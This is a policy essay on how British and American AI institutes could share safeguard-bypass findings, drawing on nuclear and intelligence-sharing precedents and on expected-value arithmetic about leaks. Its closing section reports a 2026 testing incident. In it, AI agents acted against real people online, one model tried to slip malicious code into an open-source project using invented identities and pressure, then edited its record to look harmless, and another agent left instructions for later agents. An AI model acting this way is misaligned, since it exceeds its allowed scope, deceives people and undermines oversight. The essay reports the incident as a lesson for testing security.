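The hardest decision is whether to release the wording of the bypass. It could help the American testers get other companies' models repaired, but it would help criminals just as easily if it leaked.

A simple calculation can help in deciding whether to send the wording. Say the benefit is worth 10 points if the Americans act on the wording, and there is a 0.5 chance that they will. The expected benefit is 10 × 0.5, or 5. If a leak would do 100 points of harm and has a 0.02 chance of happening, the expected harm is 100 × 0.02, or 2, so sending the wording is the better choice.

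The points have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes matter. In June, Anthropic proposed four criteria that could help the officer choose the harm figure: how much the bypass lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

The last criterion has a mixed effect on a release decision. A bypass that is easy to find is more dangerous overall, but leaking it adds less danger because criminals may find it anyway. For the same reason, an early warning is more valuable.

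Changing the figures one or two at a time shows how firm the decision is:

| Change | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 100 × 0.02 = 2 | Send |
| The partner is busy and has only a 0.1 chance of acting | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 2 | Hold |
| The chance of a leak is 0.1 | 5 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | Hold |
| Criminals have an even chance of finding the bypass anyway | At least 5 | 50 × 0.02 = 1 | Send |
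| The bypass helps with biological weapons, and the harm is 10,000 | 5 | 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 | Hold |

If the benefit and harm stay at their original values, the decision changes when the chance of a leak rises above 5%, or when the chance that the partner acts falls below 20%. These thresholds are more useful than the totals because nobody can know that the chance of a leak is exactly 2%. Two officials who guess 1% and 4% can still agree to send the wording, since both guesses are below 5%.

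The number of readers can push the risk over the threshold. If each reader independently has a 0.4% chance of leaking the wording, five readers create a risk of about 2% and 25 readers a risk of about 9.5%. At 25 the expected harm would be 9.5, well above the benefit of 5. That is why the officer named five testers and did not send the wording to the whole American institute. (Sharing with more countries multiplies the number of readers in the same way.)

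The Americans will already have the notice, so the wording should be compared with the notice alone, not with sending nothing, as in the first calculation. Suppose the notice alone gives them a 0.2 chance of finding and repairing the weakness in other models, and the wording raises that to 0.5. The wording then adds only 10 × 0.3, or 3 points. That still exceeds the expected harm of 2, but sending the wording is now worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 3%.

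When the margin is this narrow, the developer's view can decide whether to release the wording. Suppose the developer objects, and overriding it would create a 10% chance of losing early access to its models for a year. If the institute values that access at 30 points, overriding the objection adds an expected loss of 3 points, which brings the total to 5 against a benefit of 3. The officer should therefore withhold the wording and try to persuade the developer. If the developer agrees, the added loss disappears and the officer can release the wording.

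Waiting for a repair might be better still. The developer's fix would not protect other companies' models, so the British institute could ask the developer to alert those companies directly. Once all the companies had repaired the weakness, the harm from a leak might fall to 5 points and the expected harm to 0.1. The Americans could then use the wording to check the repairs.

The method has weaknesses that better estimates would not remove. It treats a 2% chance of 100 points of harm as equal to a certain loss of 2 points, but a minister might reasonably be more cautious about a rare disaster. The inputs can also depend on each other, because a partner that puts more people to work on a bypass is more likely both to act and to leak. An official who has already made a decision can also choose numbers that support it.

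Recording the estimates makes that harder to hide. Every six months the two institutes could check whether the partner acted on what it received, whether the developer objected and whether anything leaked. If the Americans had used only one of the last ten bypasses, the British officer should stop assuming a 0.5 chance that they will act on the next one. Leaks are rarer and harder to detect, so six months without a detected leak would be weak evidence of whether the true risk was 2% or 5%.

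## Admitting more countries

The calculation for the bypass assumed that only the Americans would see its wording. Canada, Australia and Germany also have AI security partnerships with Britain, and any of them might ask for the wording. Each extra country could help get the weakness repaired, but could also leak the wording. Starting in 1959, the United States faced a similar choice over nuclear secrets. It gave later partners less than it gave Britain, as the codebreakers had done with the rest of the Five Eyes.

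### What other allies received

The United States signed an atomic agreement with West Germany ten months after signing one with Britain. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1960) follows the British wording closely but leaves out the most dangerous subjects, which were weapon designs and information for developing military reactors. The two governments would exchange secret information that both judged necessary for making defence plans, training people, assessing enemies' atomic abilities and developing aircraft and missiles to carry atomic weapons.

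The agreement also barred the transfer of plutonium, enriched uranium and any part made specially for a weapon. But the United States promised to provide secret parts of the surrounding system if they would improve German training and readiness. These might include the fittings that connect a bomb to an aircraft. German crews could therefore practise with realistic equipment while the United States kept the bombs.

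In June 1964 the members of NATO signed a single agreement for the whole alliance, the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*. People call it ATOMAL, after the word stamped on its documents. Members can receive information for the same four purposes as West Germany, but the United States alone decides what is necessary. A technical annex lists what the United States may share, including the numbers, locations and explosive power of weapons available to NATO, the effects of an explosion, and what to do after an accident. The annex excludes information about military reactors and submarine propulsion, and the agreement provides no equipment.

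ATOMAL makes up for its larger membership with closer checks. Every year each member must count its atomic documents, list any that are missing and explain to the United States what it has done about them. NATO inspectors visit at least once every 12 months, and the United States receives copies of their reports. Nobody may copy a Secret document without American approval, except in an emergency.

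Joining NATO does not automatically give a country access to ATOMAL information. Spain joined the alliance in 1982 but signed the ATOMAL agreement only in 2000, according to NATO's list of parties to the agreement. Finland joined in April 2023 and signed in March 2024, according to a later NATO list. An AI exchange could similarly make members of a wider group eligible to apply for more access.

Australia received much more, but only in naval nuclear propulsion. AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States, began in September 2021 with a plan for Australian nuclear-powered submarines. Two months later the three governments signed the *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (UK government, 2024), which let them exchange information about submarine reactors but not equipment. The *Agreement for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion*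 (UK government, 2024) replaced it in January 2025. Britain and the United States may now sell Australia whole reactors, with the fuel sealed inside welded units. Australia may not use any of this for a nuclear explosive, and may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for its submarines.

| Agreement | What the partner may receive | What it may not receive |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1959 | Information for planning, training, assessing enemies and delivering weapons; some secret equipment for training | Weapon designs, weapons, their parts, or nuclear material |
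| ATOMAL, 1964 | Similar information for NATO purposes, including weapon effects and safety | Reactor or submarine propulsion information; any equipment |
| AUKUS, 2021 | Information about submarine reactors | Reactors, fuel or weapons information |
| AUKUS, 2024 | The same information, plus complete reactors and sealed fuel | Weapons information; help with enriching or reprocessing uranium |

Under the AUKUS agreements, Australia can buy a naval reactor but receives none of the weapons information that NATO members get under ATOMAL. ATOMAL, in turn, does not give those members information about such reactors. The Congressional Research Service notes that Britain is the only other country with a similar American arrangement for naval propulsion. American officials evidently decided what to share with each ally based on what it needed for a particular job, rather than on a single ranking of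 how much they trusted each one.

Two AI institutes could likewise admit a country to one working group at a time. Singapore might join a group on AI agents, which it has already helped to test, without joining one on biological weapons. This approach would also let existing members see how well a country kept less sensitive secrets.

Under the 2024 AUKUS agreement, the United States remains the originator of any reactor secret it gave Britain under the 1958 agreement, even if Britain later passes it to Australia. Under the same rule, a new member of an AI exchange would have no automatic claim to earlier findings, and the country that made each finding would still control it.

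### The International Network

The existing international network of AI institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany takes part only through the EU. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024, and its four aims were research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), members planned to share research and test results "as appropriate", which left each member to decide what was appropriate.

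In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring AI, with Britain as coordinator. The network's founding statement had also included suggesting ways to reduce AI's risks among its aims.

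Most of what the network produces is public. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a public list of agreed testing practices and unsettled questions. Members completed their first full guidance document when they met again in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's abilities. The intended readers include private testing firms.

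This openness makes the network poorly suited to sharing secrets. Its mission statement contains no rules on vetting people, storing documents or passing them on, all of which ATOMAL covers in detail. If Britain sent all the members a method for bypassing an AI model's safeguards, it would have no common procedure for finding out who had read it.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute recommends that published results explain a test's purpose, methods and uncertainties but leave out details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. This is sound advice for a public report, but a foreign government may need some of the withheld details, and the network has no secure way to send them.

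Members could add secrecy rules, but they would then have to exclude some people from meetings and perhaps some countries from the network. This would make the network less useful for agreeing on common methods, which requires wide participation. A separate exchange could use the network's methods and leave the network's meetings open.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Burnham proposed a broader agreement called the Manchester Compact. Britain hopes to conclude it in 2027, when it chairs the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". Three are that humans should be able to control AI, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should be kept from people who would misuse it. Under the other guardrail, which is the closest to an exchange of findings, developers would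 tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.

As proposed, the duty to disclose falls mainly on developers. If the NSA found that a model could disable power stations, this guardrail would not clearly require the US government to warn anyone. The guardrail also needs a specific deadline instead of "quickly". Burnham's government plans to require British providers of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and negotiators could use the same deadline for AI incidents.

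The compact would reach countries that the network does not. The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, though Singapore is not a member and Kenya is represented only through the African Union. Burnham has also offered other countries the British institute's help, and the institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Getting so many governments to agree will be difficult. In the same UN speech, Burnham called for global AI rules, which Trump rejects, and announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs both the United States and China. A narrow promise to pass on warnings might be easier to obtain than the whole compact, because each government could still decide how to regulate its own companies.

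Britain does not need a treaty to disclose its own incidents. On 28 July 2026 the British institute, AISI, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* made this public a week later, so every government could check its own tests for the same problem.

### The risk and value of another partner

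If each partner independently has a 2% chance of leaking the wording of a bypass, the chance that all *n* partners keep it secret is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five partners and 18% for ten.

Each extra partner also adds benefit, though often less than the one before. In the earlier example, getting other companies' models repaired was worth 10 points, a partner had a 0.5 chance of achieving it, and a leak would do 100 points of harm. Only one partner needs to succeed, so the expected benefit with n partners is 10 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

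| Partners | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.9 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.6 | 9.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 18.3 | 10.0 | −8.3 |

On these figures, Britain should tell two partners, because a third would add about 1.3 points of benefit and 1.9 of harm. The case for telling the second is weaker if both partners already know that the bypass exists and each has a 0.2 chance of finding and repairing the weakness without the wording. Sending the wording to the second partner as well as the first would then raise the chance of a repair from 0.6 to 0.75, adding 1.5 points of benefit and about 2 of harm.

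The result is very different for a warning about hospital software, because each country has its own hospitals to protect and the benefits add up. If a warning is worth 2 points to each of ten countries and a leak would do 5 points of harm, the total benefit is 20 points and the expected harm is 0.9. Even if every country had a 10% chance of leaking it, the expected harm would be about 3.3 points.

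The formula assumes that leaks are independent, which they may not be. Ten partners might store the wording on the same network, where one break-in would expose every copy. The chance of a leak would be 2% if partners always leaked together, however many there were, and 20% for ten partners if no two ever leaked together. Shared risks can therefore make the formula overstate the chance of a leak, provided 2% is the right figure for each partner.

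That figure is the weaker assumption. A new model that can break into well-defended networks would raise every partner's risk of a leak at once. If each of ten partners had a 6% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 46%. Adding recipients also makes a leak harder to trace, so each may be less careful. Partners also differ in risk, and one with a 10% chance of leaking is about as dangerous as five with a 2% chance each.

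### A small circle or a wide one

Supporters of a small group have other arguments besides the risk of leaks. Developers who hesitate to share findings with a second government will hesitate more to share them with ten, especially if the recipients include a regulator such as the EU's AI Office. Members must also reconcile their classification rules with those of each new country. Some new members can contribute little in return, and the founders may withhold their best findings if they stop trusting the group. The "High Trust" tier in Thurnherr's framework reflects similar caution.

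One reason to admit more countries is that AI can cause harm across borders. Criminals in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital in a third. A country that nobody warns remains exposed, and attackers can use its computers to reach others. Warning it therefore also protects the countries that already knew of the danger.

Excluded countries also have knowledge that the small group lacks. A Latin American speaker at a United Nations session pointed out that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data, including Indigenous and Creole ones. British and American testers may never find a bypass that works only in such a language, and a government that receives no warnings has less reason to send its own.

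Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the network could grow into an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries that did not meet the new agency's standards would be barred from importing the most advanced AI chips. An agency with inspectors could address some of the security concerns, but Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

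China is the hardest case. Hospitals and banks there may run the same vulnerable software as British ones, and people around the world download Chinese models. If British testers find a way to bypass the safeguards in the next version of Kimi K3, its developer, Moonshot AI, is best placed to fix the flaw. Refusing to tell Moonshot would leave users outside China exposed as well.

Chinese intelligence might exploit a flaw before others repair it, and even a vague warning could reveal how good British testers are. These are strong reasons not to send China attack methods or notice of an unrepaired flaw in Western software. They are much weaker once a repair is available, or if the flaw is in a Chinese company's own model.

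Contact with China is at least possible. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab appear alongside Japan's institute in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a public document on AI safety research. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that the American and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. But relations could easily worsen again. Only two months earlier, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the two countries as moving apart. A channel for warnings should therefore be simple enough to keep working without much goodwill, such as a named contact in each country's cyber defence agency.

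Much of the dispute over admitting more countries disappears once both sides specify what they want to share. The arguments for a small group are mostly about methods, and the arguments for a large one are mostly about warnings. These arguments still conflict when a warning reveals part of the method.

### Testing a layered design

An exchange could have three layers:

| Layer | Members | What they receive |
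|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | Two or three countries with strong testing teams and inspected security | Elicitation methods, dangerous test items and, case by case, the wording of bypasses |
| Partners | Other trusted governments, admitted subject by subject | Scores, test conditions, notices that a bypass exists and early warnings |
| Everyone | All governments and the public | Repairs, ways to protect systems and reports of serious incidents |

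The 2024 AUKUS agreement is a precedent for giving an outside body the information it needs without making it a party to the agreement. The IAEA has to check that Australia does not divert submarine fuel to weapons. The three governments promise to give the agency the information and access it needs for this while keeping their reactor secrets from it. They must agree in writing how to do both before any information goes to the IAEA.

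Suppose American testers find a flaw in a remote-access product that hospitals use in Britain, Germany, Kenya and China. They send Britain a full report, and British officials want to warn the other three countries. Because the finding belongs to the United States, the third-party rule stops them from sending even a two-sentence warning that contains no attack code.

Whether Britain could get permission to pass on the warning depends on which precedent the drafters copied. Under Article VII of the 1958 agreement, the United States could let Britain share information with another country only if US law allowed the United States to share it with that country directly. Under the same rule in an AI agreement, Britain might be able to warn Germany that afternoon, wait a week to warn Kenya and never get permission to warn China. The 2021 AUKUS agreement banned all sharing outside the three member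 countries, and no member could waive the ban. The 2024 version allows such sharing if all the members agree in writing.

Unanimous consent takes longer to obtain as more countries join an exchange. Suppose Britain needed four other members to approve sharing a warning, and each independently had a 90% chance of approving within a day. The chance that all four would approve within a day is about 66%. A country that joined to receive warnings sooner would add another required approval, which could delay warnings to others.

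The drafters could solve most of this by having the supplier separate the warning from the finding when it first sends them. The American report would come with a short version that names the product and a temporary protection, and Britain could pass that version to anyone. Intelligence agencies already do something similar when they put a less secret summary below a "tear line" in a report. The supplier could withhold the short version only under the exclusion clause, with its seven-day limit for software flaws.

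Even a short version can reveal too much. Models now find software flaws quickly, so a criminal who learns that a particular hospital product has a serious weakness can ask a model to look for it. The product's name should therefore go first to its maker and to cyber defence agencies in the inner two layers, then to everyone once a repair or temporary protection is ready. If Kenya had not yet joined the second layer, it would learn the name at the same time as China and the criminals. This drawback is a good reason to admit countries to the second layer for software warnings long before they qualify for anything more secret.

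## Preparing for leaks, cut-offs and dependence

Limiting an exchange to a few governments lowers the risk of a leak, but even an exchange between two can go wrong. An employee can leak what the partner sent, or one government can stop sending findings during an unrelated dispute. The weaker partner may become dependent on the stronger one, and legislators may lose track of what both are doing. One side's tests may also harm outsiders, as the British AI institute discovered in July 2026.

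### Leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents, many of them British, that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, had copied. An official later told the High Court that files seized from a journalist's partner at Heathrow Airport included about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents. Snowden had never worked for GCHQ, but he had access to its documents because GCHQ shared so much with the NSA.

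Ten years later, in April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman who looked after computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He had posted hundreds of secret documents on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

After Snowden, American agencies rebuilt some of their systems to record who opened which documents. According to CBC Barbados, US officials thought Teixeira's leak showed the limits of those changes. His superiors had also seen warning signs. Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court show that colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022. The next month, his superiors told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job. A colleague saw him doing it again in January 2023, but nobody removed his access.

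The Defense Department tightened its rules only after the arrest. It immediately limited its email distribution lists to people who needed the information, The Denver Gazette (2023) reported. In July the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered better oversight and tracking in all secured rooms where staff read classified material, according to WBUR (2023).

Neither leak did lasting damage to sharing among the closest allies. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025), which draws on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts, reports that the Snowden leak hurt allies' intelligence output, but that cooperation recovered after almost all the leaks it discusses. The Five Eyes countries still exchange intercepted communications automatically and in real time, according to Prospect, a British magazine.

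Relations with other allies suffered more visibly. Germany summoned the American ambassador in 2013 over reports that the United States had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The 2023 documents embarrassed South Korea by exposing its senior security officials' private concerns, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Pentagon leak sour US relationship with its allies?* recounts.

A partner can also stop sharing for a short time. In May 2017, British police stopped passing information about the Manchester Arena bombing investigation to the United States after American newspapers published leaked evidence. They resumed within about a day, after American assurances. Less visibly, a leak can reduce what countries that did nothing wrong receive. One foreign official told Byman that after a leak from an American source, the United States restricts what it shares with foreign partners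 generally. Britain could therefore receive fewer AI findings because an American had leaked some.

The AI institutes should not count on being forgiven for a leak as quickly as intelligence agencies have been. The agencies kept cooperating partly because they had worked together for decades and could not easily replace what they received from each other. The institutes have no such history, and they depend on developers who have signed no treaty. If the wording of a safeguard bypass leaked from Washington, the model's developer might end early access for both institutes, including the one that had kept the secret.

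The cases suggest watching for people who open items unrelated to their jobs, distribution lists that keep growing, and logs that nobody reads. Someone outside the testing team should review the access log for shared bypasses every week, and the partner's liaison officer should be able to see it. Each reader could also get a copy with slightly different wording around the prompt, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its reader. This would not catch a tester who remembered the prompt and typed it out, so the institutes also need a plan for the hours after a leak, beginning with a call to the developer, which can block the prompt.

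### Cut-offs

In February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States then cancelled joint exercises and stopped supplying much of the military intelligence it had been sharing. In August 1986 it also suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, its security treaty with Australia and New Zealand. Australia kept working with New Zealand but could not pass on American intelligence.

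Signals intelligence was less affected. New Zealand remained in the UKUSA alliance, and its signals intelligence agency kept intercepting communications and exchanging material with its partners. The agency opened a new satellite interception station in 1989. The rest of the relationship recovered slowly. A leaked American diplomatic cable dated the full restoration of intelligence ties to August 2009, 24 years after the refusal, and no American warship visited New Zealand until 2016.

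The American pause in intelligence for Ukraine was far shorter but more dangerous, because Ukraine was at war. President Trump and President Zelensky argued on camera at the White House on 28 February 2025. The United States suspended military aid on 3 March, and two days later the director of the CIA confirmed that the country had paused intelligence sharing too. The United States restored both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

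Accounts of what stopped during that week differ. Some reports described a complete halt, while others said the pause mainly affected information for strikes inside Russia and that some defensive warnings continued. Ukraine also lost access to commercial satellite images it had received through an American government programme. France said it was still supplying its own intelligence. British officials could also share British intelligence, but reportedly not anything that came from the United States.

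In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. For years the US Coast Guard had used such information to stop boats and arrest their crews, but in September 2025 American forces began destroying boats instead, killing the people on board. According to CNN, Britain paused the sharing more than a month before the report because British officials believed the strikes broke international law and did not want to be complicit.

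Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false. The British government would not discuss intelligence matters but described the United States as its closest security partner. Without official confirmation, it is hard to say how long the pause lasted. CNN's report concerned only the boats, and nothing suggested that Britain had reduced the rest of its intelligence sharing.

These governments had different motives. The United States was punishing New Zealand for a policy it disliked and putting pressure on Ukraine to negotiate. Britain apparently wanted to avoid helping with killings it thought unlawful. Governments could withhold AI test results for the same reasons. A president might hold back results to win a trade concession, or a British official might refuse to send details of a software flaw because American agencies planned to use it in an attack that British lawyers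 considered illegal.

Each cut-off followed a visible change. New Zealand's Labour Party won the 1984 election after promising to keep nuclear weapons out. Ukraine had five days between the argument and the confirmation, and the Americans had started using intelligence about the boats in a new way. For an AI exchange, the signs might be a minister linking cooperation to an unrelated dispute, a partner using findings for a new purpose, or replies that suddenly take twice as long. There may be little warning, as when the White House asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers.

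Even a short pause can do harm. If an institute has three weeks to test a new model before release, a pause as long as Ukraine's would take up a third of that time. Every finding the two governments had exchanged would be out of date before a pause as long as New Zealand's ended.

An agreement cannot prevent a determined government from stopping the exchange, but it can make a suspension narrower. It should require the government to name the categories it is suspending, give its reason and set a date for review. Britain could then withhold software flaws while still sending test scores, much as it reportedly withheld intelligence on boats but kept sharing the rest. Duty officers should keep standing authority to send urgent warnings during a suspension. Stopping them would then require a written order from a senior official, and few officials would want to sign one that stopped warnings to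 an ally about a danger to its hospitals.

The register of shared findings should also record which country produced each part. In the New Zealand and Ukraine cases, other allies could continue sharing, but only their own material. If a British report mixed American and British work, Britain might have to withhold the whole report from a country that the United States had cut off.

### Dependence

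Critics of the 1958 agreement argue that it turned Britain's nuclear weapons into a branch of the American programme. Britain adapted an American warhead soon after the exchange began, and it still buys some non-nuclear warhead parts from the United States. Its submarines carry Trident missiles drawn from a shared stock that the Americans maintain in Georgia. A separate 1963 sales agreement, later extended to Trident, covers the missiles, so the 1958 agreement accounts for only part of Britain's dependence.

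In 2014 the Trident Commission, a group of senior British politicians and former officials, concluded that the British deterrent would probably last for months rather than years if the United States withdrew all its help. In 1960 Britain had given up its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile carried by aircraft. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt two years later for its own reasons, and Macmillan had to negotiate for Polaris submarine missiles instead.

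The British government replies that the deterrent is operationally independent. Only the prime minister can authorise its use, and a submarine at sea needs no American code or permission to fire. Britain designs and builds its own warheads, though some parts are American. Supporters add that buying parts from an ally saves money and that Britain could replace them if it had to. They point to France, which builds its own missiles and warheads at greater cost.

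The government is right about a crisis this week and its critics are right about a rupture lasting several years, so the two sides are mostly talking about different periods. It is harder to tell whether the agreement caused the reliance. Britain had its own working hydrogen bomb by 1958 and could have continued alone, but it had struggled to get that far and might have ended up with fewer or less reliable weapons. It seems to have made a reasonable bargain, with drawbacks that would become clear only if the Americans withdrew.

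Dependence might also make Britain reluctant to disagree with Washington. This is hard to test, because nobody outside government sees the objections ministers decide not to raise. But Britain stayed out of the Vietnam War, and if CNN was right, it withheld intelligence on the boats in 2025 while relying on the United States for much else.

Intelligence partnerships also give countries greater capability at the risk of dependence. In evidence quoted in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *International Partnerships* (2023), GCHQ said that partnerships gave it technical capability "far beyond what the UK could afford alone". A study cited by Byman found that the United States supplied 90% of the intelligence shared with Australia through the Five Eyes. South Korea, which relies on American satellite images and intercepts, has worried that the United States selects what it shares to steer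 South Korean policy. Partly for that reason, South Korea has built some of its own systems, even though they duplicate American ones.

Dividing intelligence work between allies can leave one dependent on the other, as happened to Australia. During the Second World War, its codebreakers concentrated on studying the pattern of Japanese messages, while the Americans did much of the codebreaking. When the United States temporarily pulled back from the Pacific after the war, Australia had little ability to break codes on its own.

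The British and American AI institutes could make the same mistake if the British institute tested only for biological risks and the American one only for hacking. The split would save money at first, but the British testers who understood hacking would leave, and nobody at the British institute could tell whether an American hacking score was right. Early signs of this dependence would be a subject in which the British institute had no specialist, or a year in which it never disagreed with its partner.

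A better arrangement would let each institute lead on some subjects while keeping a small team in every subject. Once a year, each could test a model without any of its partner's methods. If the British testers broke in seven times with American methods but only twice without them, they would know where to spend money. They should run the exercise on a model that anyone can download, since a real cut-off might also remove their early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly argue that the British institute has a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers.

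### Weak accountability

Parliament has little control over the 1958 agreement. Under British law, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. MPs can delay it by voting against it, but the government does not have to give them time for a vote. When the two governments extended the agreement in 2014, critics obtained only a debate in a side chamber, which could not block the extension.

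Some critics also think the agreement is unlawful. In July 2004 two lawyers, Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, advised campaigners that there was a strong argument that renewing it would breach Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith. In the lawyers' view, a government that commits itself to another ten years of improving its weapons is moving away from disarmament.

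The government replied that the agreement complies fully with the treaty. Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons, which the 1958 agreement also forbids, but does not stop two recognised nuclear powers from exchanging information about them. The government also argued that Article VI sets no timetable for disarmament and does not prohibit maintaining existing weapons in the meantime.

The reply is convincing on Article I but weaker on Article VI, because a country can obey the ban on transfers and still fail to negotiate in good faith. No court has settled the matter. The Marshall Islands sued Britain over Article VI at the International Court of Justice, but in 2016 the judges dismissed the case without deciding whether Britain had broken the treaty.

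No equivalent treaty covers AI, but governments may sign one. If the Manchester Compact obliged its members to disclose serious AI risks quickly, a secret British–American exchange could conflict with it. Drafters can avoid this by stating which obligation takes priority. Publishing a summary of the legal advice before ratification would let critics challenge its reasoning while the text could still change.

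Publishing more would not be enough, because some secrets can be seen by only a few legislators. In Britain these are mainly the members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers with access to highly classified material. After an inquiry into international partnerships, the committee concluded that the intelligence agencies generally manage them well. But it also complained that the agencies had caused "entirely unnecessary delays", despite their statutory duty to give it information that it properly requests.

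The Intelligence and Security Committee has a broader complaint about its powers. Its *ISC Annual Report 2022 2023 Press Release* (2023) protested that effective scrutiny of national security was "being prevented", contrary to commitments the government had given Parliament. In December 2025, its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) welcomed the first signs of action on the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit.

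An AI exchange could easily escape the committee's oversight, because the committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies and the British institute belongs to the science department. The committee's usual work would cover a bypass sent through GCHQ, but might not cover the same bypass sent from one institute to the other. The agreement, or the British law that implements it, should give the committee access to every hazardous finding exchanged, whichever department sends it.

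The main argument against this is that legislators may leak. Byman writes that American allies have worried that Congress will reveal what they share, but that many of the leaks blamed on Congress come from the executive branch. The committees could also do most of their work without the dangerous details. To judge whether officials withheld too much, a member needs to know that a bypass existed, who received it and when, but very rarely needs its wording. Slow answers to these simple questions would be a good early sign that oversight was failing.

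### Mishaps in a partner's hands

The British institute's July 2026 incident began during an ordinary hacking test, in which the institute had asked AI agents to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents open internet access, both common in such tests. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents began acting against real people and organisations.

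In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. One agent also left instructions and accounts online, which later agents found and used.

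AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five.

Much of the institute's response would reassure a foreign partner deciding whether to trust it. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert on 28 July. The institute notified GitHub, then published its account on 4 August, and planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It also admitted that a faulty prompt in some runs had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, and that nobody had told the agents to leave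 outsiders alone.

The institute's discovery of the problem is less reassuring, because the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had no system for watching these tests as they ran. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

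The institute suspended its most dangerous hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that it could resume most testing that week, about nine weeks after the alert. By then it had made the three changes it had promised:

- It had tightened controls on internet access, which testers must now justify instead of getting it by default.
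- It had introduced monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- It had reassessed how it designs tests and the environments where they run, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, which the institute described as only a first phase. Developers evidently still trusted the institute with powerful models, since it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November. The pause overlapped with the September dispute over British access to new American models, but American officials did not publicly cite the incident as a reason.

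The institute isolated the test machines from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But if it had been running an American test network with American passwords on it, the US government would have wanted to know that day whether an agent had sent any of that material elsewhere. The public could reasonably have waited a week for a full account. The agents might also have damaged a third country's systems, and the United States would then have had to explain why its test network was involved.

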